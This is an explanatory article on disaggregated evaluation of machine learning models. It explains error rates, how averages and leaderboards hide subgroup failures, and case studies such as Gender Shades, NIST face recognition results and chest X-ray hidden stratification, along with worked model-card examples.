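# Disaggregated evaluation in model cards and audits: reporting where AI models fail

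## Background: test scores, leaderboards and model cards

A model card is a short document that developers publish with a machine learning model to state what the model is for, how they tested it and how well it performed. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. They wanted cards to include disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for different groups of people and different conditions, such as older women or photographs in poor light, because an average over everybody can look good while the model fails some people badly.

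### Testing on held-out data

A machine learning model learns from examples. To build one that reads handwritten digits, developers collect small greyscale images and pair each with its label, the correct digit from zero to nine. They train the model on one part of the collection, the training set, and hold back the rest as the test set (also called the evaluation set or holdout set). After training, they run the model on every test image, compare each prediction with its label, and use a fixed rule, the metric, to summarise the comparisons as a number. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) notes that current methods get about 99.87% of the test images right on MNIST, a famous collection of such digits. Researchers now consider MNIST too easy to be of much use.

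Developers hold data back because a model can memorise its training examples, so a perfect score on them doesn't show how well it handles new images.

For a model f and a test set of n cases, where case i has the input xᵢ and the label yᵢ, Freiesleben and Zezulka write the score as the *empirical error*:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ is the metric, which assigns a penalty to each prediction. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical error is the share of test cases that the model gets wrong, and accuracy is one minus that share.

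The score on those n cases matters mainly as an estimate of the *expected error*, the average penalty on new cases from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for this estimate to be reliable. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The cases must also be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them.

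Independence is hard to verify for language models because they train on huge scrapes of the web, and an evaluator rarely knows which test questions, or close variants of them, were in the training data. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* compares the result to an exam in which the worse student may have crammed harder. The requirement of a single distribution is easier to overlook. A test score reflects the mixture of cases in the test set, and it applies only where the mixture is similar. If developers test a face detector on studio portraits of thirty-year-olds, the score describes its performance only on portraits like those.

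### The confusion matrix and its error rates

A bare count of mistakes lumps different kinds of mistake together. Take an invented example. A model looks at 100 photographs of moles and flags the ones it classes as melanoma, a skin cancer. Biopsies have shown that 20 of the moles are melanomas and 80 are harmless. A *confusion matrix* sorts the 100 cases by what they are and by what the model predicted:

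| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Melanoma** | 15 true positives (TP) | 5 false negatives (FN) | 20 |
| **Harmless mole** | 10 false positives (FP) | 70 true negatives (TN) | 80 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

"Positive" means that the model flagged the case, whether or not that is good news for the patient. The four inner cells are enough to calculate accuracy and four error rates.

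| Measure | In words | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the model gets right | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 85/100 = 85% |
| False positive rate | Of the harmless moles, the share that the model flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| False negative rate | Of the melanomas, the share that the model misses | FN / (FN + TP) | 5/20 = 25% |
| False discovery rate | Of the flagged moles, the share that are harmless | FP / (FP + TP) | 10/25 = 40% |
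| False omission rate | Of the moles not flagged, the share that are melanomas | FN / (FN + TN) | 5/75 = 6.7% |

The names of these error rates are easy to mix up, but the rates have different denominators. In melanoma screening, the false negative rate is the share of patients with melanoma whom the model misses, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without it whom the model flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged patients who don't have melanoma, and the false omission rate is the share of unflagged patients who do. These last two rates apply when a doctor has only the model's output to go on because the biopsy hasn't been done.

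The false discovery and false omission rates also depend on how common melanoma is among the people tested, which matters when comparing groups. If the same model were tested on 800 harmless moles instead of 80, with the same 20 melanomas and the same false positive and false negative rates, it would flag 100 harmless moles and 15 melanomas. Its false discovery rate would rise from 40% to 87%. Two groups of patients can therefore have very different false discovery rates even though the model is equally good at recognising melanomas and clearing harmless moles in both.

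Many models output a score, say between 0 and 1, and developers choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. For a melanoma classifier, a lower threshold catches more melanomas but raises more false alarms. People can disagree about which error is worse. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the people running the system may care most about a low false negative rate and the people being watched about a low false positive rate. They advise developers to list all four error rates and explain which ones they prioritized and why.

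Models with other kinds of output need other metrics, such as word error rate for speech recognition. Evaluators can compute those for each group too.

### Leaderboards and the appeal of one number

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models, usually by an *aggregate score*, which is one number that summarises performance over one or more whole test sets. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) distinguishes static leaderboards, which score every model on the same fixed test set, from arena leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank models by the votes of people who compare their outputs.

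The practice of comparing AI models by test score owes a lot to DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. In the 1960s, AI researchers promised DARPA that they would solve translation or object recognition within months or years, and they came nowhere near it. DARPA had no good way to tell whether its money was buying progress. In the late 1980s, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, it settled on concrete problems with public training data and unseen test data, so that anyone could compare rival teams' scores.

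Machine learning competitions work the same way. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how organisers keep a holdout set secret and use it to rank entrants on a public leaderboard. Researchers were less careful with popular benchmarks. They put the test sets online and tested against them repeatedly, although such reuse appears to void the method's statistical guarantees.

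The ranking of image-recognition models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, carries over well to many other datasets, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay. It even carries over to ImageNot, which researchers made as unlike ImageNet as they could while matching its size. The models' accuracies do not carry over, even between similar datasets. This is a decent argument for using leaderboards to find the better of two methods, but it doesn't support using the winning score to predict how often the model will be right in a particular hospital.

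Even the order of models is less reliable on language model leaderboards, which often merge many tasks into a single ranking. The same essay points out that adding weak models to such a leaderboard can change the order at the top. The leader's score is also likely to be too high, because a model that ranks first among many probably had some help from chance. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates the size of this error. On Tau2 Airline, a test of customer-service agents, the correction lowers the leader's score by 3.07 percentage points, after which five of the seven models share the leading tier.

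Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers. All eight distrusted leaderboard rankings but, according to the interviewers, still used them as a rough aid. One described a ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space". Five wanted separate scores for separate tasks instead of a single number. The sample is tiny, and five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, which seems inconsistent with the claim that all of them used the rankings. Still, it is believable that people use rankings this way, since nobody has time to try every model and a sorted column is quick to read.

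### The model card

A place in a ranking is not enough to choose a model for a real job, but in 2018 buyers often had little else. Mitchell and colleagues pointed to systematic errors in commercial models for face detection, criminal justice and toxic comment detection that came to light only after the models were in use and the people affected had complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, which led to *Gender Shades*, a study of errors by skin tone and gender. The documentation for such models, if it existed, gave little information about their performance or likely pitfalls.

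Mitchell and colleagues found precedents for reporting by group in other industries. Car-safety testers began to use crash-test dummies modelled on a typical female body only after studies of real side impacts showed that women had a higher risk of serious head injury than men. Drugs that companies had tested only on men led to overdoses in women. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results broken down by groups such as age, race and gender. Mitchell and colleagues also took the idea of listing unsuitable uses partly from warning labels on food and toys.

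A card in their design runs to one or two pages and has nine parts:

1. **Model details:** developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address.
2. **Intended use:** the main uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope.
3. **Factors:** the characteristics along which performance may vary, and those that the developers tested.
4. **Metrics:** the performance measures, any decision thresholds, and the method for estimating uncertainty.
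5. **Evaluation data:** the test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and any preprocessing.
6. **Training data:** the same details where possible, or at least how the data divide among groups.
7. **Quantitative analyses:** the results, broken down by the chosen factors.
8. **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, possible harms, and steps to reduce them.
9. **Caveats and recommendations:** untested groups, further tests to run, and other advice.

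The paper includes two filled-in examples, one for a smile detector and one for a classifier of toxic comments.

Model cards were meant to help developers compare their model with others, companies decide whether to adopt it, and people harmed by a model seek a remedy. That is hard to do in two pages, particularly when the writers are usually the people who built the model. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's quality depends on its writers' integrity, and they did not expect any standard, at least in the near term, to be strict enough to prevent misleading cards. They recommended using other checks alongside cards, including third-party audits.

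### Disaggregated evaluation, evaluation reports and audits

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a disaggregated evaluation as one that assesses and reports a system's performance separately for different groups of people. For model cards, the term needs a slightly wider sense that includes conditions, because a face detector may do worse with a cheap camera or in dim light regardless of who is in the picture. A *factor* is a characteristic evaluators use to break down the results, such as age or lighting, and a *group* is the people or cases that share a value of that factor. Results are *unitary* for groups defined by one factor, such as women, and *intersectional* for groups defined by two or more, such as older women.

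Disaggregated evaluation uses almost the same calculation as ordinary evaluation. Evaluators sort the test cases by group, build a confusion matrix for each group, and compare the error rates. They also need a record of which group each test case belongs to, and few test sets included one when Mitchell and colleagues wrote.

An *evaluation report* records who ran one evaluation, what they tested, on which data and in what setup, and what they found. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard format for these reports, with fields for the source of the result, the model, the settings, the metrics with their scores and, optionally, the outcome of each test case. One field states whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the test. Because each report covers one evaluation, a model with a single model card may have hundreds of evaluation reports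 from separate evaluators.

An *audit* is an examination of a system against stated expectations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a systematic process in which a qualified party reviews an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Barocas and colleagues likewise reserve the word for an official examination with agreed roles and expectations. Such an audit would cover procedures and documents as well as outputs, and a disaggregated evaluation would be one part of it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use the word more loosely in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, where they count estimating a single gap between two groups as an audit task. They also see momentum towards compulsory audits and similar assessments, and cite recent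 laws in New York City, California and the EU.

A developer's model card presents selected test results for one model. An evaluation report describes a single test in enough detail for outsiders to interpret its result and compare it with others. Auditors can use both as evidence, checking them and the organisation's procedures against the stated expectations.

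## How one average hides failures

A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each group, weighted by the group's share of the test cases. A model can therefore get every case from a small group wrong with little effect on its overall accuracy.

### The weighted average

Suppose that every test case belongs to exactly one of k groups. If group i makes up a share wᵢ of the test set, and the model's accuracy in that group is aᵢ, then

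overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Barocas and colleagues give an extreme example with 100 test cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every case in group A right and every case in group B wrong, so its overall accuracy is 90%. A system that is 90% accurate in both groups would get the same score, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell the two systems apart.

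A model's overall accuracy limits how badly it can do on any one group. At worst, all of its errors fall in that group. If the overall accuracy is a and the group's share of the test is w, the accuracy in that group is at least 1 − (1 − a)/w. A model that scores 99% overall must get at least 98% right in a group that makes up half of the test and at least 80% right in a group that makes up 5%, but it can get everything wrong in a group that makes up 1%.

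### Rare classes

An average can also hide failures on particular classes, the categories that a classifier chooses between. If 10 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, a program that always answers "no tumour" scores 99% accuracy but misses all 10 tumours.

*Macro-averaging* exposes failures on rare classes that overall accuracy hides. Evaluators compute the accuracy within each class and then take the plain mean, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A program that labels every scan healthy gets 100% of the healthy scans right and 0% of the tumours, so its macro-average is 50%, no better than flipping a coin. Researchers call this average of per-class accuracies *balanced accuracy*.

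A macro-average is still an average, and it works best with few classes. With a hundred classes, a model that always misses one and gets everything else right has a macro-average of 99%.

### How the mix of cases changes a ranking

Each group's share of the test data can also change how models rank on a leaderboard. For example, model A might be right for 95% of the majority and 60% of a minority, while model B is right for 92% and 85%.

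| Minority's share of the test set | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.3% | 91.7% | A |
| 10% | 91.5% | 91.3% | A |
| 20% | 88.0% | 90.6% | B |
| 50% | 77.5% | 88.5% | B |

If the minority's share of the test set is m, model A scores 95 − 35m per cent and model B scores 92 − 7m. The scores are equal when 28m = 3, or m is about 10.7%. Model A scores higher below that share, and model B scores higher above it. The people who put the test set together therefore determined which model ranks first when they set the minority's share, probably without meaning to.

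If 100 of 2,000 patients (5%) are from the minority, model A would make 135 errors and model B would make 167, so A is more accurate overall. But 40 of A's errors would fall on minority patients, compared with 15 of B's. A hospital that chose A over B would therefore see 57 fewer errors on majority patients and 25 more on minority patients. A has the better average, but people may reasonably disagree about whether that trade is a good one.

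If one model is less accurate than another in every group, it can't have higher overall accuracy on the same test set. Both averages use the same group weights, so lower accuracy in every group produces a lower average.

This guarantee no longer holds when the models are tested on different sets of cases. Suppose model C correctly handles 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and model D handles 92% and 65%. If C's developer tests it on a set with 90% easy cases, C scores 87%. If D's developer uses an even split, D scores 78.5%. Model C appears well ahead although D is better at both kinds of case, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. It can easily mislead buyers who compare accuracies from two companies' own tests.

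### Why the area under the ROC curve behaves differently

Medical studies often report another single number, the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of positive cases a model flags against the share of negative cases it flags, as the score threshold for flagging falls. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Perfect ordering gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

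Because AUC compares pairs of cases, it can't be split by group in the way accuracy can. Some pairs take their positive case from one group and their negative case from another:

AUC = sum over all i and j of pᵢ × qⱼ × AUCᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the positives, qⱼ is group j's share of the negatives, and AUCᵢⱼ is the probability that a positive from group i scores higher than a negative from group j. Within-group results cover only the terms where i = j.

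An invented example shows how much the other terms can matter. At hospital X, a model gives every sick patient a score of 0.9 and every healthy one 0.6. At hospital Y, perhaps because of a different scanner, it gives the sick 0.4 and the healthy 0.1. The AUC is a perfect 1 within each hospital. When evaluators pool equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each hospital, a quarter of the pairs compare a sick patient at Y (0.4) with a healthy one at X (0.6). The model ranks all of these pairs in the wrong order, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. A second model with an AUC of 0.9 for every kind of pair would rank first with a pooled AUC of 0.9, despite being worse in both hospitals.

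The pooled figure can also overstate a model's performance. Suppose 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones are at hospital X, and the rest are at hospital Y. A model that detects only the hospital, scoring every scan from X as 1 and every scan from Y as 0, has a pooled AUC of 0.90 but an AUC of 0.50 within each hospital, which is no better than chance.

### Gender Shades

By 2017, several companies were selling software that labels a face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three such classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of faces were too unbalanced to test them with: people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of the US government's IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience.

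Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The classifiers made these errors:

| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
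|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Reporting results by gender alone or by skin type alone would have shown only part of this. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people. Lighter-skinned women lowered the first average and darker-skinned men lowered the second, because both groups had far fewer errors.

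A more typical test set would have made all three products look better. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women. If IBM's classifier had the same group error rates there, its weighted-average accuracy would be about 95%, instead of the 87.9% that Buolamwini and Gebru measured.

Differences between the photographs could also have explained the disparity, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and covered a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's classifier got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group wrong and made no other errors. This is good evidence against blaming the photographs, but it doesn't prove that skin tone itself was the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that facial geometry or ways of presenting gender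 that were rare in the training data may have contributed.

The error rates describe products from 2017, and the companies later worked to reduce the gaps. Similar gaps occur in systems that don't analyse faces. Barocas and colleagues cite one study in which all six object classifiers were less accurate on household photographs from poorer countries, and another in which speech recognisers made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers.

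### Face recognition today

Face recognition software compares photographs to determine whether they show the same person, which is a different task from gender classification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms from many companies and publishes their results by group.

Face recognition algorithms are now excellent overall. According to Grother's *Face Recognition* (2026), a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed 100% of the time if the person is in the database and the photographs are recent and good enough. The caveats on the same slide include twins, deliberate attacks and demographics.

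Much of the demographic problem lies in *false matches*, where the software takes two different people for the same person. As NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains, the testers measure this rate on pairs of high-quality portraits of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with one threshold per algorithm for everyone. Grother gives these rates for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics produced in March 2023:

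| Group, by country of birth | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The threshold was supposed to give an overall rate of about 1 in 33,000. Even the rate for the Polish men is higher than that, presumably because people of the same sex, age and origin are harder to tell apart than random pairs. The rate for the Nigerian women is more than 200 times that of the Polish men.

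A face recognition search compares one face with everybody in a database, so even a low false match rate can produce many false alarms. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) uses a hypothetical database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the database, roughly 200 of the women and 8 of the men will match somebody. The average false alarm rate is about 10%, but the rate is about 20% for women and 0.8% for men.

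In one highlighted result from NIST's real search test, the false alarm rate for East Asian women is about 200 times the rate for East European women. The database holds more than three times as many East Asian women, which creates more chances of a false match but explains only a small part of the difference. In another highlighted result, no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women.

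Algorithms generally produce more false matches for women, for the old and the very young, and for Asian and African faces. Exceptions include some Chinese algorithms with low false match rates on Chinese faces. Differences in false negatives, where the software fails to recognise someone who is in the database, are much smaller and don't always follow the same pattern. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 22.3% of males and 15.5% of females when the stored photograph was ten years old and showed a young teenager. Among adults, men were easier to recognise.

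These differences matter most when someone acts on a match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving a face recognition error in the United States as of March 2026.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

NIST could break down its results by sex, age and country of birth because it had records of them. Sometimes nobody has recorded the group that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *hidden stratification* for data that contain unrecognised subsets which may affect a model's performance.

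Researchers studied a neural network that reproduced a well-known model for reading chest X-rays, using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Its AUC for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, was 0.87. A radiologist then went through its mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

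The model had apparently learned to treat the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. That makes its average seriously misleading, because patients with a drain already have a diagnosis. The model was far weaker on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

The three AUC figures are not quite consistent. Only the positive cases are split by drain status, so if both subsets were compared with the same negatives, the overall AUC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The paper doesn't explain why it is 0.87 instead, but this difference is small compared with the 0.17 gap between the subsets.

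Models failed on other subsets for other reasons. A model for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of the fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. A model that classified limb X-rays as normal or abnormal had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this last gap matters to patients, since the disease is rarely an urgent finding.

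*Beyond Metadata* (2026) still uses hidden stratification to explain why medical imaging systems can do well on average but fail on clinically important subsets, and it notes that the available records often don't identify those subsets. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that models were more likely to miss architectural distortion, one type of abnormality, even after allowing for breast density, race and age. Race had no significant association with missed cases, so a breakdown by race alone would not have revealed this weakness.

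Large general-purpose models can be weak on rare findings too. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* (2026) compared language models that accept images with experienced intensive care doctors. On findings related to collapsed lungs, the models had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.500, which is what a program gets by always giving the same answer. The doctors scored 0.773 on good X-rays and 0.986 on poor ones. Doctors are unlikely to read bad images better than good ones, so the higher score on poor X-rays is probably due to the small number of positive cases, and the study describes this comparison as exploratory.

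With so few positives, a model could miss every one and still have high plain accuracy. But rarity is probably not the whole explanation, because the models were also close to chance when judging the position of a catheter's tip.

### The case against aggregate reporting

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) argues that people can't easily tell from an aggregate score how well a system will do in a specific situation, which they need to know before they use it for driving or diagnosis. In one of its examples, a breast cancer system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the average might replace its radiologists, even though the pattern of errors is a reason to use both.

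They also object to averages over unrelated tasks. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, covers both causal reasoning and knowledge of sports. A simple average gives the two equal importance, so whoever publishes it has made a choice that few people would defend if asked.

Burnell and colleagues want developers to break down results by any feature likely to affect performance, and to explain how they aggregated the rest. They want benchmark designers to vary those features on purpose and label each test case with them. They also ask for the result on every test case, which would let outsiders compute breakdowns the developer never considered. They cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results fully.

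Disaggregated evaluation takes money and time because someone has to label the cases and decide which features matter. Patterns in small subsets can also arise by chance. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks and say evaluators should weigh them against the consequences of a failure. By that standard, detailed results are clearly worth having for a cancer detector but may not be for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

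They also criticise leaderboard culture, which rewards researchers for beating the previous best score and gives them little reason to study where a system fails.

### What a single score is good for

Burnell and colleagues concede that aggregate metrics show performance "at a glance" and allow simple comparisons. These benefits are substantial, because a ranking quickly cuts a list of two hundred models to a handful. When the metric is accuracy on a shared test set, no other model can beat the top-ranked one in every group, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies. The shortlist may still omit the best model for a particular minority.

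A shared score also makes results comparable. Readers can compare two developers' scores on the same test, but not breakdowns for which each developer chose its own groups. This comparability attracted DARPA in the 1980s, and image-recognition models do tend to rank in the same order from one dataset to another.

Single scores are also harder to cherry-pick than breakdowns. If a developer records five yes-or-no characteristics for each test case, the breakdown has 10 unitary results and 40 intersectional results for pairs of characteristics. A mediocre model will usually come first in a few of those 50, and its developer can advertise only those. A competition organiser can prevent this by fixing the test and the score before anyone enters. For breakdowns, Burnell and colleagues similarly recommend specifying the important features beforehand where possible, and correcting for the number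 of comparisons.

The protection is only partial, because a developer can still choose which leaderboards to mention and an organiser's choice of tasks can favour certain models. A single score is a sensible way to decide which models to examine further, but a poor basis for deploying one where errors can hurt people.

### Worst-group accuracy and weighted scores

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. In the earlier example it is 60% for model A and 85% for model B, whatever the minority's share of the test set. It is still one number, so organisers can rank models by it and set the ranking rule in advance. Developers also can't use a good result in a large group to hide a bad result in a small one.

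Researchers also train models to perform better on the worst group. *Beyond Metadata* describes one such method, GroupDRO, as the standard approach when developers know the groups. Similarly, NIST advises operators of face recognition systems to set the threshold to limit false alarms in the group that has the most. Its tables include the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, which shows how far the worst group is from a typical one.

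Worst-group accuracy ignores everything outside the worst group. By this measure, a model with 70% accuracy in each of two groups beats one with 95% and 69%, though hardly anyone would prefer the first model. The score also covers only the groups evaluators list. Before the radiologist noticed the chest drains, evaluators would not have scored patients without drains as a separate group. The worst group is often small, so its result is noisy.

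A *weighted score* is less drastic. Evaluators still take a weighted average of the group scores, but they choose the weights instead of using each group's share of the test set. A hospital could use each group's share of its own patients. If 30% of those patients belong to the minority, model A scores 84.5% and model B 89.9%, even if A scored higher on the original test set, where the minority made up only 5%. Evaluators could also weight all groups equally (macro-averaging over groups) or give more weight to groups for whom an error does more harm.

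Weighted scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same weights, and a developer who chooses the weights after seeing the results can still cherry-pick. People will also disagree about the right weights. If the developer publishes the accuracy for each group alongside the score, readers can recalculate the score with their own weights.

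## The results table of a model card, step by step

Developers report a model's results by group in the seventh section of its card, "quantitative analyses". They first have to decide which groups and conditions to compare, which errors to count, and how high a score must be before the model flags a case. They record these choices in the sections on factors, metrics and evaluation data, and the results are hard to interpret without those sections.

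### Factors, metrics and a threshold

Mitchell and colleagues divide factors into groups, instruments and environment. For a face detector, the groups might be people of different ages or skin types. The instrument is the camera, including its lens and any software that blurs the background of a portrait. The environment includes the lighting and the humidity. Face detectors tend to be less accurate in humid air.

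The card separately lists relevant factors, which the developers expect to affect performance, and evaluation factors, which they report results for. If the lists differ, the developers should explain why. The reason is often a lack of labels. A cautious buyer should compare the two lists early, because any factor that appears only in the first is a known gap in the testing.

Next, the developers choose metrics. For a classifier, these are the four error rates from the confusion matrix. For a model that outputs a score, such as a risk assessment, Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of results across groups, for example by its median and spread. If a metric depends on a threshold, the card should give the threshold and the reason for it. Ideally, Mitchell and colleagues would like digital cards to include a slider that lets readers see how the results change with the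 threshold.

The developers then run the model on the test set and calculate the metrics for each group. They report unitary results first, then intersectional results. If possible, they give each result a *confidence interval*, a range computed from the sample that shows how uncertain the result is.

### A worked example

Suppose a company builds a model that flags job applications for interview. To test it, the company has experienced recruiters read 1,100 applications and decide which applicants are qualified. Group 1 is the 1,000 applicants with a domestic degree, and group 2 is the 100 with a foreign degree. The model gives each application a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above 0.5.

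| | Qualified, flagged (TP) | Qualified, not flagged (FN) | Unqualified, flagged (FP) | Unqualified, not flagged (TN) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 470 | 30 | 25 | 475 | 1,000 |
| **Group 2** | 30 | 10 | 15 | 45 | 100 |
| **Everyone** | 500 | 40 | 40 | 520 | 1,100 |

The model classifies 1,020 of the 1,100 applicants correctly, so its overall accuracy is 92.7%. The error rates by group look much worse. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

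| Measure | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 25/500 = 5.0% (3.4 to 7.3) | 15/60 = 25.0% (15.8 to 37.2) | 7.1% |
| False negative rate | 30/500 = 6.0% (4.2 to 8.4) | 10/40 = 25.0% (14.2 to 40.2) | 7.4% |
| False discovery rate | 25/495 = 5.1% (3.4 to 7.3) | 15/45 = 33.3% (21.4 to 47.9) | 7.4% |
| False omission rate | 30/505 = 5.9% (4.2 to 8.4) | 10/55 = 18.2% (10.2 to 30.3) | 7.1% |
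| Accuracy | 94.5% | 75.0% | 92.7% |

Qualified applicants will care most about the false negative rate. The model misses a quarter of them in group 2, compared with 6% in group 1. The false positive rate matters to the company if it wants to avoid interviewing unqualified people.

Interviewers meet only the applicants the model flags, so the false discovery rate measures the mistakes they see. A third of the group 2 applicants they meet are unqualified, compared with one in twenty from group 1. Interviewers could easily come to distrust foreign degrees because of the model's errors.

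The false omission rate is useful to a recruiter who has time to reread some of the rejected applications. Rereading all 55 from group 2 would find 10 qualified people, while rereading a random 55 from group 1 would find about three.

None of the intervals for group 2 overlap with those for group 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. The size of the gaps is much less certain. The model could plausibly miss anywhere from 14% to 40% of qualified group 2 applicants.

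An intersectional result divides the groups further. Suppose 15 of the 40 qualified applicants in group 2 are women, and the model overlooks 7 of them, along with 3 of the 25 men. The false negative rate is then 47% for the women and 12% for the men. The difference is large but uncertain, since the interval runs from 25% to 70% for the women and from 4% to 30% for the men. The company has good reason to test more applications from women with foreign degrees, but it shouldn't put much weight on the 47%.

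### The smile detector

One of the two example cards from Mitchell and colleagues describes a neural network that classifies faces as smiling or not smiling. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto trained and tested it on separate parts of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They meant it for tasks like adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photographs to blind people and finding smiling photographs in an album. They ruled out using it to detect emotions, because the labels record only whether a face looks like it is smiling.

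The relevant factors in the card are gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. The developers tested only gender and age, the only two labelled in CelebA, and they explain that no public dataset of smiles had labels for the others. Annotators had judged both from the person's appearance, choosing between male and female and between young and old.

The card gives all four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, where each falls between 4% and 14%. The 95% confidence intervals come from *bootstrap resampling*, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the test cases and measuring how much the result varies.

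The model had a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for the other groups, meaning that when it classified an older man as smiling, it was much more likely to be wrong. Its false negative rate was higher for men as a whole, so it missed a larger share of their smiles. Describing how the model performs on men requires both the first result, which is intersectional, and the second, which is unitary.

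The false discovery rate could be high because older men in CelebA smile less often than other people, even if the model is no worse at reading their faces. The false positive rate is a better check.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may not suit a diverse group of users and may be best where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence, as in an app that picks out "fun moments". This advice is slightly at odds with the results, since such an app would too often classify unsmiling older men as smiling, although few users would mind at these error rates.

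### The toxicity scorer

The other example card covers the toxicity model in Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. The model scores a comment from 0 to 1 for how likely people are to perceive it as toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw intended the model to help human moderators, and the card rules out fully automated moderation.

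According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw's first model did well on its test set, but users found that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing identity terms such as "gay". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced this problem to the training data, which in that study were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If the share of toxic comments in the training data was similar to that in the study's general test set, about 9.6%, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and the model learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

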